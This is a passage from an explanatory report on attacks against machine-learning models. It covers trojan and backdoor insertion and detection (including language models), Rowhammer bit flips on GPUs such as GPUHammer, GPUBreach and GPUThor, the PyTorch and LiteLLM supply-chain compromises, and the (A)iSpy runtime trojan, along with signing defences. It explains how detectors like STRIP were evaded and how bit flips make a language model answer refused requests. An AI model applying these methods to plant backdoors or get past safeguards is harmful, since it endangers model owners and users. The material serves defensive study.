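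An intruder with administrator privileges may be able to switch off the checker or replace the stored hash. The check is therefore reliable only if it runs somewhere the intruder can't reach.

### Protected execution

A trusted execution environment is a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. An administrator outside the region can't read or change the memory inside it, so the attack by Costales and colleagues would fail when the malware tried to overwrite the weights. The environment also provides attestation, a signed report of the software loaded at launch, which a customer can verify remotely.

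This protection now extends to the GPUs that run large models. Nvidia's H100 encrypts data traveling to the chip but not data in the chip's memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell generation protects the weights in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on H100-generation GPUs, compute-heavy inference ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data was slower. It also reports that on Blackwell systems with several GPUs, customers still can't verify the software that manages the connections between the GPUs.

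Researchers have broken this kind of protection with an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a small device between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reported that stolen attestation keys could also undermine Nvidia's version. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system's core. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that the need for physical access does little to reduce the concern, because these environments are supposed to resist attackers who have it.

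It is a real obstacle to malware that arrives over the internet, though. Attackers are more likely to get in through a bug in the protected program itself. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an inference server, like those found in vLLM, is already inside the protected region, and a report on the software loaded at launch won't show what happened afterwards.

Models on phones have received less attention. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on users' devices. About half of the proposed defences aimed to prevent model theft, although only a quarter of the attack papers were about theft.

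### Looking for a trojan without the original

An owner with a trusted copy of the model can detect any change by comparing hashes. Someone who has only the suspect model has to look for signs of a trojan in its behaviour or weights.

One detection method, STRIP, blends each input with random training pictures and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A trigger tends to produce the same prediction whatever else is in the picture, so unusually low variation suggests a trigger. Costales and colleagues evaded STRIP by adding two terms to the loss that kept the mean and spread of this measure at normal levels. For the digit classifier, the evasion lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and the trigger's success rate from 99.97% to 95.16%, so the attack still met their standard.

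Detectors that examine weights have improved, but they raise many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to help design one that looks for neurons with unusual weights in a model's last layer. It caught 32 of 35 edited language models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one in 1,000 downloaded models contained such a trojan, fewer than one in 100 of the models it flagged would have one. The edited models all came from the same type of attack, so the detector might do worse on others.

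They also asked two leading AI models to inspect each language model directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and flagged only one clean model, but it gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also cleared 41% of the edited ones. Like GPT-6 Astra, Tanveer's scanner did not clear any clean models. It correctly classified four of five trojaned models but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

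### Can analysts now read an attacker's purpose?

The best evidence that large language models can sometimes detect a trojan from a model's weights comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026). Bulut trained versions of a small language model, some with a trojan that made the code they generated contact a different web address. A script compared each version's weights with the original's and listed the words that the change affected most. A large language model then read this one-page list, along with a description of what the training was supposed to do.

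It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and correctly described what the trojan did in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. This is direct evidence against the claim that altered weights hide their purpose, at least for a simple trojan in a small model when the analyst has the original model.

The method found none of 48 trojans in adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a model, and it never found a trojan that altered the web address by a single character. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it. A test that ran the original and altered models on only six example tasks did at least as well. Using its results, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47.

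The method also depends on a language model's vocabulary, which the script uses to translate a change in weights into words. An image classifier has only its class names, so an analyst might learn that a patch favours the answer "dog", as the CIFAR-10 patch did, but not what the trigger looks like.

Other studies of language models' internals give mixed evidence on whether trojans can be detected there. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced triggers that make a model switch languages to roughly the first quarter of its layers. But these trojans used the same components the model normally uses to handle languages, so detectors that look for abnormal components could miss them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that two detectors based on a model's internal activity did little better than chance on a complex trigger, while a method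 that doesn't rely on activity patterns was nearly perfect.

The argument that weights hide an attacker's purpose has therefore weakened since 2020, though less for the image classifiers that Costales and colleagues attacked than for language models. Owners may be able to limit the damage without reading the weights. If they kept the inputs, they can run them through both the original and the altered model to see which answers changed. For a trojan that exists only in memory, they would have to save a copy of the altered weights before restarting the program.

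## Bit flips in GPU memory

Costales and colleagues' malware needed administrator privileges to overwrite a model's weights in memory. An attacker without those privileges can sometimes change the weights using Rowhammer, a method that exploits a physical weakness in the memory chips that hold them. Rowhammer has worked on the main memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade, and since 2025 it has also worked on some of the graphics cards that run neural networks.

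### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read any cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which makes the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. This normally does no harm, because the chip refreshes every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row more than about ten thousand times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a nearby row can lose enough charge to change its bit. The next refresh then preserves the wrong value.

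Operating systems stop programs from writing to each other's memory, but this doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker's program only reads its own rows, which may be next to a row that holds someone else's model.

Attackers can flip only the bits in weak memory cells, which are rare and stay in fixed places. They first look for these cells in memory allocated to their own program, then release that memory and try to get the victim's data placed there. As with Costales and colleagues' malware, the change lasts only until the victim's program reloads the model.

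### One flip in a 16-bit weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the half-precision format, one bit gives the sign s, five bits give a whole number E (the exponent) and ten bits give a whole number F (the fraction). The weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1,024).

A weight of 0.0625 is 2⁻⁴, so E is 11, or 01011 in binary, and F is 0. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16. Flipping it from 0 to 1 raises E to 27 and the weight to 2¹², or 4,096, while most other flips change the weight much less.

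| Bit that flips | Exponent E | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.0625 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 11 | 0.06256 |
| Sign bit | 11 | −0.0625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 10 | 0.03125 |
| Third exponent bit | 15 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 27 | 4,096 |

Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and trained models have few weights outside that range. In a 16-bit number with five exponent bits, flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In a 32-bit number, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip multiplies it by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

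Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight is either 0.0625 or −0.0625. Even if all the weights had the same sign, they would add up to only 62.5. If a bit flip changes one weight to 4,096, that weight far exceeds all the others combined, and the neuron passes a huge number to the next layer whatever the picture shows.

A flip can also do damage that doesn't show up in a test on clean inputs. Half precision stores zero as sixteen 0 bits, and flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 2. If this happens to the third weight of the three-input linear model, the input (1, 1, 0) still scores 3 because its third value is 0. But a perturbation of just over 0.6 is now enough to change the model's decision, compared with more than 1 before the flip. In a real model, the inputs to a weight are seldom all zero, so a flip this large would usually reduce clean accuracy too.

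### Random flips and chosen flips

A single bit flip in memory can remove most of a neural network's accuracy, even though engineers can delete or round off many of its weights with little loss. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which a single flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that 40% to 50% of a model's weights could each cause a loss of more than 10% if the wrong bit flipped. A Rowhammer attacker on the same machine, with no knowledge of the model, could cut its accuracy by up to 99% with one flip.

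These results are compatible with the older belief that most random errors are harmless. If only the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight matters, and only in 45% of the weights, then about one random flip in 70 does noticeable damage. A single random flip is therefore a poor attack, but 50 of them have about an even chance of including at least one that does damage.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers removes most of this danger, because an integer has no exponent, so a flipped bit can't change a weight from 0.0625 to 4,096. But integer storage doesn't stop an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used the gradient of the loss to find the bits that mattered most, much as the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change to a picture. Flipping 13 bits out of 93 million cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from 69.8%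 to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The same three researchers then used chosen flips to insert a trojan. Their Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) required flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a version of ResNet-18 for small photographs. The altered model stayed close to its normal accuracy on ordinary pictures, but assigned 92% of pictures containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

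Later attacks needed fewer flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) inserts a trojan with one bit flip. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) uses at most 25 flips to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse.

An attacker needs white-box access to the model to choose which bits to flip. Each chosen bit must also be stored in a weak memory cell, and such cells are scarce.

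### GPUHammer: eight flips

For years, Rowhammer research focused on a computer's main memory. Large models mostly run on GPUs, which have their own memory, and it was unclear whether an attacker could read that memory fast enough to flip bits. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that this was possible on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They attacked four banks (sections of a memory chip that operate separately) and produced eight bit flips in total.

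Lin and colleagues attacked five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%.

With so few flips, an attacker needs some luck. If weak cells were equally likely to fall under any of a weight's 16 bits, the chance that at least one of eight would fall under the top exponent bit would be

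1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%.

The attack also requires the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim's model, with the data of both in the same memory bank. This can happen in a cloud service that lets several customers take turns on one GPU. The GPU's error correction has to be off as well.

Nvidia's answer was to turn on error correction. In its July 2025 security notice, Nvidia pointed out that the researchers themselves had found this "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

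### GPUBreach: an altered maths library

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used a bit flip to gain access to all of a GPU's memory, which is more powerful than damaging a weight. Each program on a GPU has its own private set of addresses, which a page table in GPU memory translates into physical locations. The team used Rowhammer to flip a bit in the attacker's own page table, so that one entry pointed to another part of the page table. The attacker's program could then edit its own translations to read anything in the GPU's memory, or change it with ordinary writes, which are exact, unlike Rowhammer flips.

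In one demonstration, the team altered a single branch, an instruction that selects which code runs next, in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. Image classifiers that used the library fell from as much as 80% accuracy to zero. The attack changed the program that computes f but not the parameters θ, so a hash check of θ in memory would have found nothing wrong. To detect the attack, an owner would also have to check the library's code on the GPU.

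Lin and colleagues call this stealthier than tampering with weights. It is harder to detect by inspecting the weights, but an accuracy of zero would be obvious almost at once from the model's answers. An attacker who can write to any memory location could instead make a more selective change, such as inserting a trojan, as Costales and colleagues did with administrator privileges.

The team also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory and stole secret keys from an encryption library. They then used the GPU to gain full administrator control of its host computer. This last attack matters even to people who don't share their GPU, because any program they run with ordinary privileges could try it. It worked even when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access, was switched on. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host computer,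 but only with the IOMMU off.

All the GPUBreach experiments assumed error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out cards of this type with it off by default. The default is off because error correction can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory.

### How error correction works

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data. A simple but wasteful version would store each bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000. If one copy flips, giving 0001, the hardware can recover the 0 by taking the majority value. If two copies flip, giving 0011, the hardware can detect the error but cannot correct it, because the copies are tied. If three copies flip, giving 0111, the hardware takes the majority value of 1, wrongly changes the remaining 0 to match, and records a successful repair.

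Nvidia uses a much more compact error-correcting code with the same weakness. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) inferred from experiments that one byte of check bits protects each 16-byte block. The card silently repairs one flip in a block. If it detects two, which it can't repair, it stops every program on the GPU. When the researchers produced three flips in one block, the card changed a fourth bit and counted the result as a corrected error.

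An attacker therefore needs several flips in the same block, and how often that happens depends steeply on the total number of flips. If N flips fall at random among B blocks, about

N² / 2B

blocks contain two. When Lin and colleagues ran the 2025 attack on four banks of an A6000, they got 22 flips. Those banks contain about 34 million blocks, so the expected number of double flips is less than one in 100,000. Nvidia's advice was sound for an attack of that strength. But the square in the formula means that 1,000 times as many flips produce a million times as many double flips.

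### GPUThor: flips by the thousand

GPUThor, which the team made public in August 2026, activates the row next to the target about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. It does this by spreading out its reads so that the GPU doesn't merge them and timing them around the memory's built-in countermeasure. On the same A6000, the number of flips rose from 22 to 57,247.

The team attacked four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with 94,389 flips, or about 377,000 per gigabyte. This is not far below the roughly 550,000 per gigabyte that the best attacks have produced in ordinary computer memory.

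Across the four cards, 387 blocks contained two flips and two blocks contained three. The random-scatter formula predicts about 49 double flips for the A6000 and about 266 for the A5000, and the team counted 53 and 306. The error-correcting code seems to have failed mostly because there were so many flips.

Lin and colleagues made these counts with error correction off, so they show how many errors the code would have failed to repair. Three of the cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn error correction on. The team repeated the attack with error correction on using the A6000 in their own laboratory, and caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent miscorrection in four banks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes over the host computer on all four cards with error correction on,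 but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000.

The most dependable result is denial of service. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering, and each one ended every program on the card and forced a reset. If a cloud provider takes 20 minutes to restore a machine, as an earlier study found, the card would be out of service almost a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card set a flag that qualifies it for replacement as defective, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

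Taking control is also possible but slower. The team needed about four days to find suitable weak cells on the A6000, then less than two minutes to gain control of its memory. The silent miscorrection then let them take over the host much as GPUBreach had, even with the IOMMU on. An attacker can also exploit the uncorrectable errors, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one. The attacker's program can use the corrupted page table during that time, and the steps needed to take over the host took less than 1 millisecond. This version works only with the IOMMU off.

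### Could a flip corrupt a model unnoticed?

The Next Web infers that a silent miscorrection on a GPU running a model leaves "a wrong weight nobody will find", though Lin and colleagues did not test GPUThor on any model. The Next Web is partly right but probably misidentifies the danger.

A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, or 128 bits. In a silent miscorrection, hammering flips three of those bits and the faulty repair flips a fourth. If the four bits are randomly distributed, the chance that at least one is a top exponent bit is about 23%. If none is, the weights change by moderate amounts, as in most rows of the table above, and the model will probably answer almost exactly as before. If at least one is, at least one weight is likely to become enormous, and many of those errors would lower accuracy enough for someone to notice. An owner could miss an error that spoils only some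 answers, but the attacker would have little control over which ones.

Such errors are also rare. Hammering the A6000 for several days produced one, and in that time the card would have recorded a great many corrected errors and crashed dozens of times.

GPUThor's extra flips don't make the Targeted Bit Trojan practical either, because they are unlikely to be in the right places. Suppose an attacker wants to flip one particular bit in a model and can move the data containing it to any position in the A6000's memory. GPUs normally allocate memory in pages of 2 megabytes, so there are about 24,600 positions. If weak cells are as common in the rest of the card as in the four banks, the chance that at least one position puts a weak cell under that bit is about 28%. For two particular bits in the same page, the chance is about one in 230,000, and for 84 it is effectively zero. One-flip trojans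 are much more plausible, provided the attacker has some choice of which bit to flip.

The larger risk to models comes from an attacker gaining control of the memory. An attacker who has corrupted a page table can change a model's weights through ordinary writes, and the hardware computes matching check bits. Error correction protects data against accidental changes after it is written, but does not check who wrote it. An attacker could therefore install a carefully trained trojan without causing further memory errors. Nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence on a card with error correction on, but GPUBreach showed that the same kind of access is enough to change a model's answers with it off.

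### Which graphics cards are vulnerable

All the cards on which GPUThor worked use GDDR6 memory and belong to Ampere, a generation of Nvidia chips from 2020. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on an A30, which uses a stacked type of memory called HBM2. They also found none on several newer cards with GDDR6. CyberInsider reports that, according to Nvidia, the same access patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

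The absence of flips is reassuring for the largest models, which run mainly on server cards with HBM, such as the H100. The memory may be sound, or it may just have a different countermeasure that nobody has bypassed yet. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips connected to special equipment began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row. GDDR6 had no known Rowhammer flips until 2025.

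Newer server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would weaken the denial-of-service attack. But their error correction has the same strength, so Lin and colleagues expect that three flips in one block would get past it too, if someone found a way to cause them.

### Shared GPUs and what owners can do

Cloud companies share GPUs between customers because one customer often can't keep an expensive card busy. An attacker can get access to a shared card by renting time on it, without a stolen password or software exploit. Giving each customer a separate card would keep attackers from sharing a card with their victims, but The Next Web points out that it would also raise prices at companies that rent out GPUs by the hour. Separate cards also don't protect a customer who runs an untrusted program on their own card.

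Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026, according to a summary by OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computers for scientific research. Nvidia still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre cards where security matters most. The problem has no CVE number, and a driver update alone can't fully fix it because the weakness is in the hardware.

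Nvidia also suggests watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Hammering a card with error correction on produces far more corrected errors than normal use, so an alert administrator could catch an attacker during the days spent searching for weak cells. However, Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The A6000 produced up to 1,500 flips an hour, so its count might become unreliable within a working day. The counter also records silent miscorrections as successful corrections.

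Future memory could count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, or use an error-correcting code that can repair several flips in a block. Both take extra hardware, and stronger codes would use more memory and bandwidth. Model owners can get partial protection from software instead. A program can look for weights far outside their usual range, which would catch a 4,096 among values below 2, and repeated hash checks of the weights in memory would catch any flipped weight. Neither check would detect a changed instruction in a maths library.

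The code for GPUBreach was already public when the GPUThor paper appeared. The GPUThor team planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026, at the start of the conference where they were due to present it. It is unclear whether anyone has used the GPUThor code outside a laboratory since then.

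## Compromised packages, model files and runtimes

A Rowhammer attacker has to get a program onto the same graphics card as the victim's model. Other attackers instead hide malicious code in something the victim will download and run.

People who use a published model usually download software packages, a file of parameters θ, and a runtime, the program that plans the model's arithmetic and sends it to the processor or graphics chip. An attacker may have tampered with any of these before they reached the user. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack.

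### The fake PyTorch dependency of 2022

Python programmers install packages with pip, a tool that normally downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which pip fetches automatically.

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly test version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own site. An attacker published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and pip gave PyPI's copy precedence. According to PyTorch, people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. The attack did not affect the stable version.

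The malware collected the user's name, the computer's settings, up to 1,000 files from the home folder, and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It sent this data out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. It ran only if a program imported the fake package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and put a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

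This malware ran on computers where people were building and training neural networks. It could have tampered with their models, but it only copied files.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different AI models. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds its owner's keys, the passwords programs use to access paid AI services.

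On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used when building LiteLLM. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which exposed a token, a long password that let them publish under LiteLLM's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the malware stole credentials, tried to spread to connected machines and left the attackers a way back in.

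PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time, so nearly half of the installations must have fetched the newest version automatically. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

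Developers can avoid this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package they have approved. They can also set pip to ignore anything published in the last few days. The first report of the LiteLLM malware came 79 minutes after the upload, so a three-day wait would have been long enough. But waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends exempting them.

Stolen credentials can lead to more supply-chain attacks because some belong to people who publish packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a May 2026 campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. One of the Python packages was the French company Mistral AI's software for using its models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacted Mistral's service without using that package.

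### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a published package. Its *Security Update* (2026) on that attack lists isolated environments and stronger security checks among the changes. But LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a version containing malware.

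Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how this happened. In May, the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The intruder now controlled all that code and used this access to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers.

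A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could approve a release. The intruder pointed the pipeline at a malicious copy of the code, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang thinks relaxing the rule made little difference, because the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway.

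The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole cloud logins, saved browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the keys to AI services stored in LiteLLM's database, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. It ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours.

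Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Investigators call this "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account and the victim gets the bill. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the malicious release.

### Model files that run code

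Many PyTorch models come in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects, not just a list of numbers. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run a program as soon as someone loads it. The program can do anything malware from a package can, such as stealing passwords or changing θ.

Scanners can check these files for suspicious instructions, but attackers can sometimes evade them. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by the security company JFrog that found three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, one such scanner.

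Newer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and their labels, so the file contains no instructions to run. A bug in the program that reads the file could still let an attacker in. These formats also don't protect against a trojan in the parameters, which consists of ordinary numbers and changes what the model does with its inputs.

### What intruders have wanted

None of the outside attackers in these cases is known to have changed a model's answers. The same is true of the intruders in the MLflow and LiteLLM server break-ins described earlier, who took credentials and mined cryptocurrency, and of the strangers who apparently used exposed Ollama servers to run their own models. Wang reviewed the October intruder's activity in LiteLLM's other systems and found that the intruder had searched for more keys, mainly to AI services.

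The clearest exception is a case cited in *Sentry*, in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged its internal models. This shows that sabotage of models does happen, but it is weak evidence that outsiders would do the same, since they would first have to break in and would also need a reason to want the models to fail.

Known cases may also underrepresent tampering, because theft is easier to notice. Stolen credentials lead to strange logins and unexpected bills, while an altered model gives some wrong answers. The malware in both LiteLLM attacks also gave the attackers continued access to machines that may have been relaying prompts and answers. They could have rewritten those answers without changing a model, and the victim might not have noticed.

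### (A)iSpy, a trojan planted by the runtime

In July 2026, Rahaman and colleagues published an attack that a supply-chain attacker could use against the model itself. It hides in a runtime extension. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because every type of chip needs its own code, and they let extensions work directly on the model's numbers because copying them would be slow.

The main version of (A)iSpy targets ONNX Runtime, which can train models as well as run them. It is disguised as an extension that speeds up training, and can read and change each batch's gradient before the runtime uses it to adjust θ.

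An attacker who can only contribute training data usually has to alter 5% to 10% of it to plant a trojan, but someone who adds pictures to a public collection typically controls less than 0.1% of it. With (A)iSpy, one picture supplied by an accomplice is enough.

The accomplice puts the trigger on a picture, gives it the label that the trojan should produce, and adds a faint pattern c that looks like random noise. If x is the picture with its trigger, the accomplice submits x + αc, where α is a small number. The extension knows c in advance and computes a score for each training picture z:

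ρ(z) = (z · c) / (c · c).

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The values of c are positive and negative in a random order, so for an ordinary picture they nearly cancel and the score is close to zero. For the marked picture, the score is

(x · c) / (c · c) + α,

which is close to α. The pattern is spread over the whole picture, so the score still stands out after training software has altered some of the pixels.

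When the extension finds the marked picture, it subtracts αc so that the model learns the trigger instead of the noise. It then inserts the picture into the next 200 batches and multiplies its gradient by 5, which gives the picture about 1,000 times its normal influence.

Rahaman and colleagues calculate that this raises the share of trojaned data from 0.02% to an effective 20%. But 0.02% is one picture in 5,000, and the full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. One picture in that set would make up an effective share of only 2%, and reaching 20% would take 2,000 repeats. The extension can adjust the number of repeats to suit the data, but the paper gives 200 for the single-picture tests.

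### Results and missed warnings

With a white square as the trigger and a single marked picture, the trojan worked on 97.2% of triggered pictures from CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3% without the extension. On ImageNet, the figures were 92.9% and 0.1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2%. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of more than 97% on three collections, but its detailed results support this only for CIFAR-10.

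The extension is needed only during training, because the finished model carries the trojan in θ and will behave the same way on a computer with an uncompromised runtime. The model's file was the same size as a clean model's and had the same number of operations, so inspecting the model's structure would not have revealed the trojan.

Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on the extension, and none identified it as malicious, including ClamAV, which had more than 3.6 million signatures of known threats. The researchers acknowledge that no public rules describe this type of trojan, so the result shows a gap in the rules and doesn't prove that scanners couldn't detect it with new ones.

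On CIFAR-10, two filters that search training data for suspicious pictures found 96% and 98% of the altered pictures when these made up 2.5% of the data, but they missed the single marked picture every time. Such filters look for clusters of similar oddities, which one picture can't form. A monitor that tracked the timing and activity of each layer performed no better than guessing.

The team also used the extension to steal training settings, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. It hid 14 bits in a language model's weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 of them, and an accomplice with a copy of the model recovered every bit in all 57 tests. The value of these settings is less clear, because Rahaman and colleagues compared them with settings picked at random, whereas a competent rival would start from a sensible guess.

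### What (A)iSpy assumes

The victim has to install the malicious extension. Rahaman and colleagues cite the LiteLLM attack as evidence that this is realistic. That attack is good evidence that attackers can get malware onto AI developers' computers, but weaker evidence that anyone wants to do what (A)iSpy does, because the LiteLLM malware stole credentials.

The victim also has to train a model with software that gives extensions enough access. ONNX Runtime's training mode gives them unusually broad access, while PyTorch's is narrower. An extension to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, can access only the numbers that the runtime passes to it. People who only run models are not exposed to the training attack, but the researchers also built a version that alters a clean model's outputs as it runs.

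The attack may not need an accomplice. An extension that can change training inputs and labels could add the trigger to a few pictures itself, and the team's method of leaking training settings through a model's answers inserts made-up examples in much the same way. An accomplice can choose a new trigger without changing the extension, but has to get a picture into the right training set at the right time, which a real attacker might prefer to avoid.

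### How signing works

A publisher can sign the hash of a package or a model. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, uses a certificate to tie each signature to an identity and records the signature in a public log. By checking the signature, a user can then detect whether someone has altered the file on a model-sharing site, during the download or on the user's own disk.

Hashing a large model takes time. *Sentry* reports that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash. The usual method works through the file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once has no advantage.

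*Sentry* describes a system that uses a Merkle tree instead. The system divides the model into blocks, hashes each one, and hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. Eight blocks need 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 hashes, but a GPU can compute them in four rounds. If one block changes, the system has to recompute only four of the 15 hashes. It checked models up to 269 times as fast as a conventional processor.

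The timing of the check matters as much as its speed. Some computers send a model from storage to the GPU without passing it through the main processor, and a check of the file on disk can't detect changes made on the way. Sentry checks the model's numbers once they are in GPU memory, so it should catch malware that alters a model during loading, as in the demonstration by Qi and colleagues, provided the malware can't interfere with the check.

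Training data poses another problem, because training software shuffles it and often combines several sources. For this, Sentry can hash each block of data separately and add up the results. If A and B are sets with nothing in common, then

H(A and B together) = H(A) + H(B),

where the addition wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. The total doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the GPU can process the pieces in whatever order is convenient. Even so, it wouldn't stop (A)iSpy's accomplice, who could sign the marked picture like any other contributor. A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but the supplier may be dishonest.

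### When the signer or the runtime is compromised

Signatures can help users detect the kind of attack made on LiteLLM in March, but not the kind made in October. In March, the attackers had a stolen publishing token. PyPI now encourages developers to use a publishing method that gives each release a signed record of the pipeline that made it. A release uploaded with a stolen token would lack the usual record, so users who check for it could notice the problem. In October, the malicious release came from the usual pipeline and had a valid signature, so it would have passed the same check.

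LiteLLM has since switched to "keyless" signing, which replaces the permanent signing key with a temporary one for each release, so an intruder can no longer steal a key and sign malware elsewhere. But an intruder who controls the pipeline can still have it sign malware, as happened in October. A separate approval that nobody can switch off remotely would have been a better defence against that attack.

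Sentry assumes that publishers and users run its software on secure computers. If a developer trains a model with (A)iSpy in the runtime, the developer will sign the trojaned model in good faith, and every user's check will succeed. The signature may even make things worse by giving people a reason to trust the file. The signing key is also at risk, because Sentry copies it into GPU memory to sign a model there, and GPUBreach stole secret keys from GPU memory.

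Signing the extension doesn't solve the problem either, since a signature covers the extension's code and not what that code does to a model. Rahaman and colleagues also point to research on compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. In that research, small rounding differences introduced by a compiler turned a harmless model into a trojaned one, so users could verify the original file and still run the trojaned one.

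To limit a malicious extension, Rahaman and colleagues suggest restricting which numbers it can access and repeating a sample of its work on a different runtime. The comparison is difficult because it would have to ignore the slight differences between uncompromised runtimes without missing an attack. The researchers have not built either defence.

A signature still stops the many attackers who can alter a file but can't sign it, including most of those who might break into a model-sharing site or tamper with a download.

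### AI and the cost of a break-in

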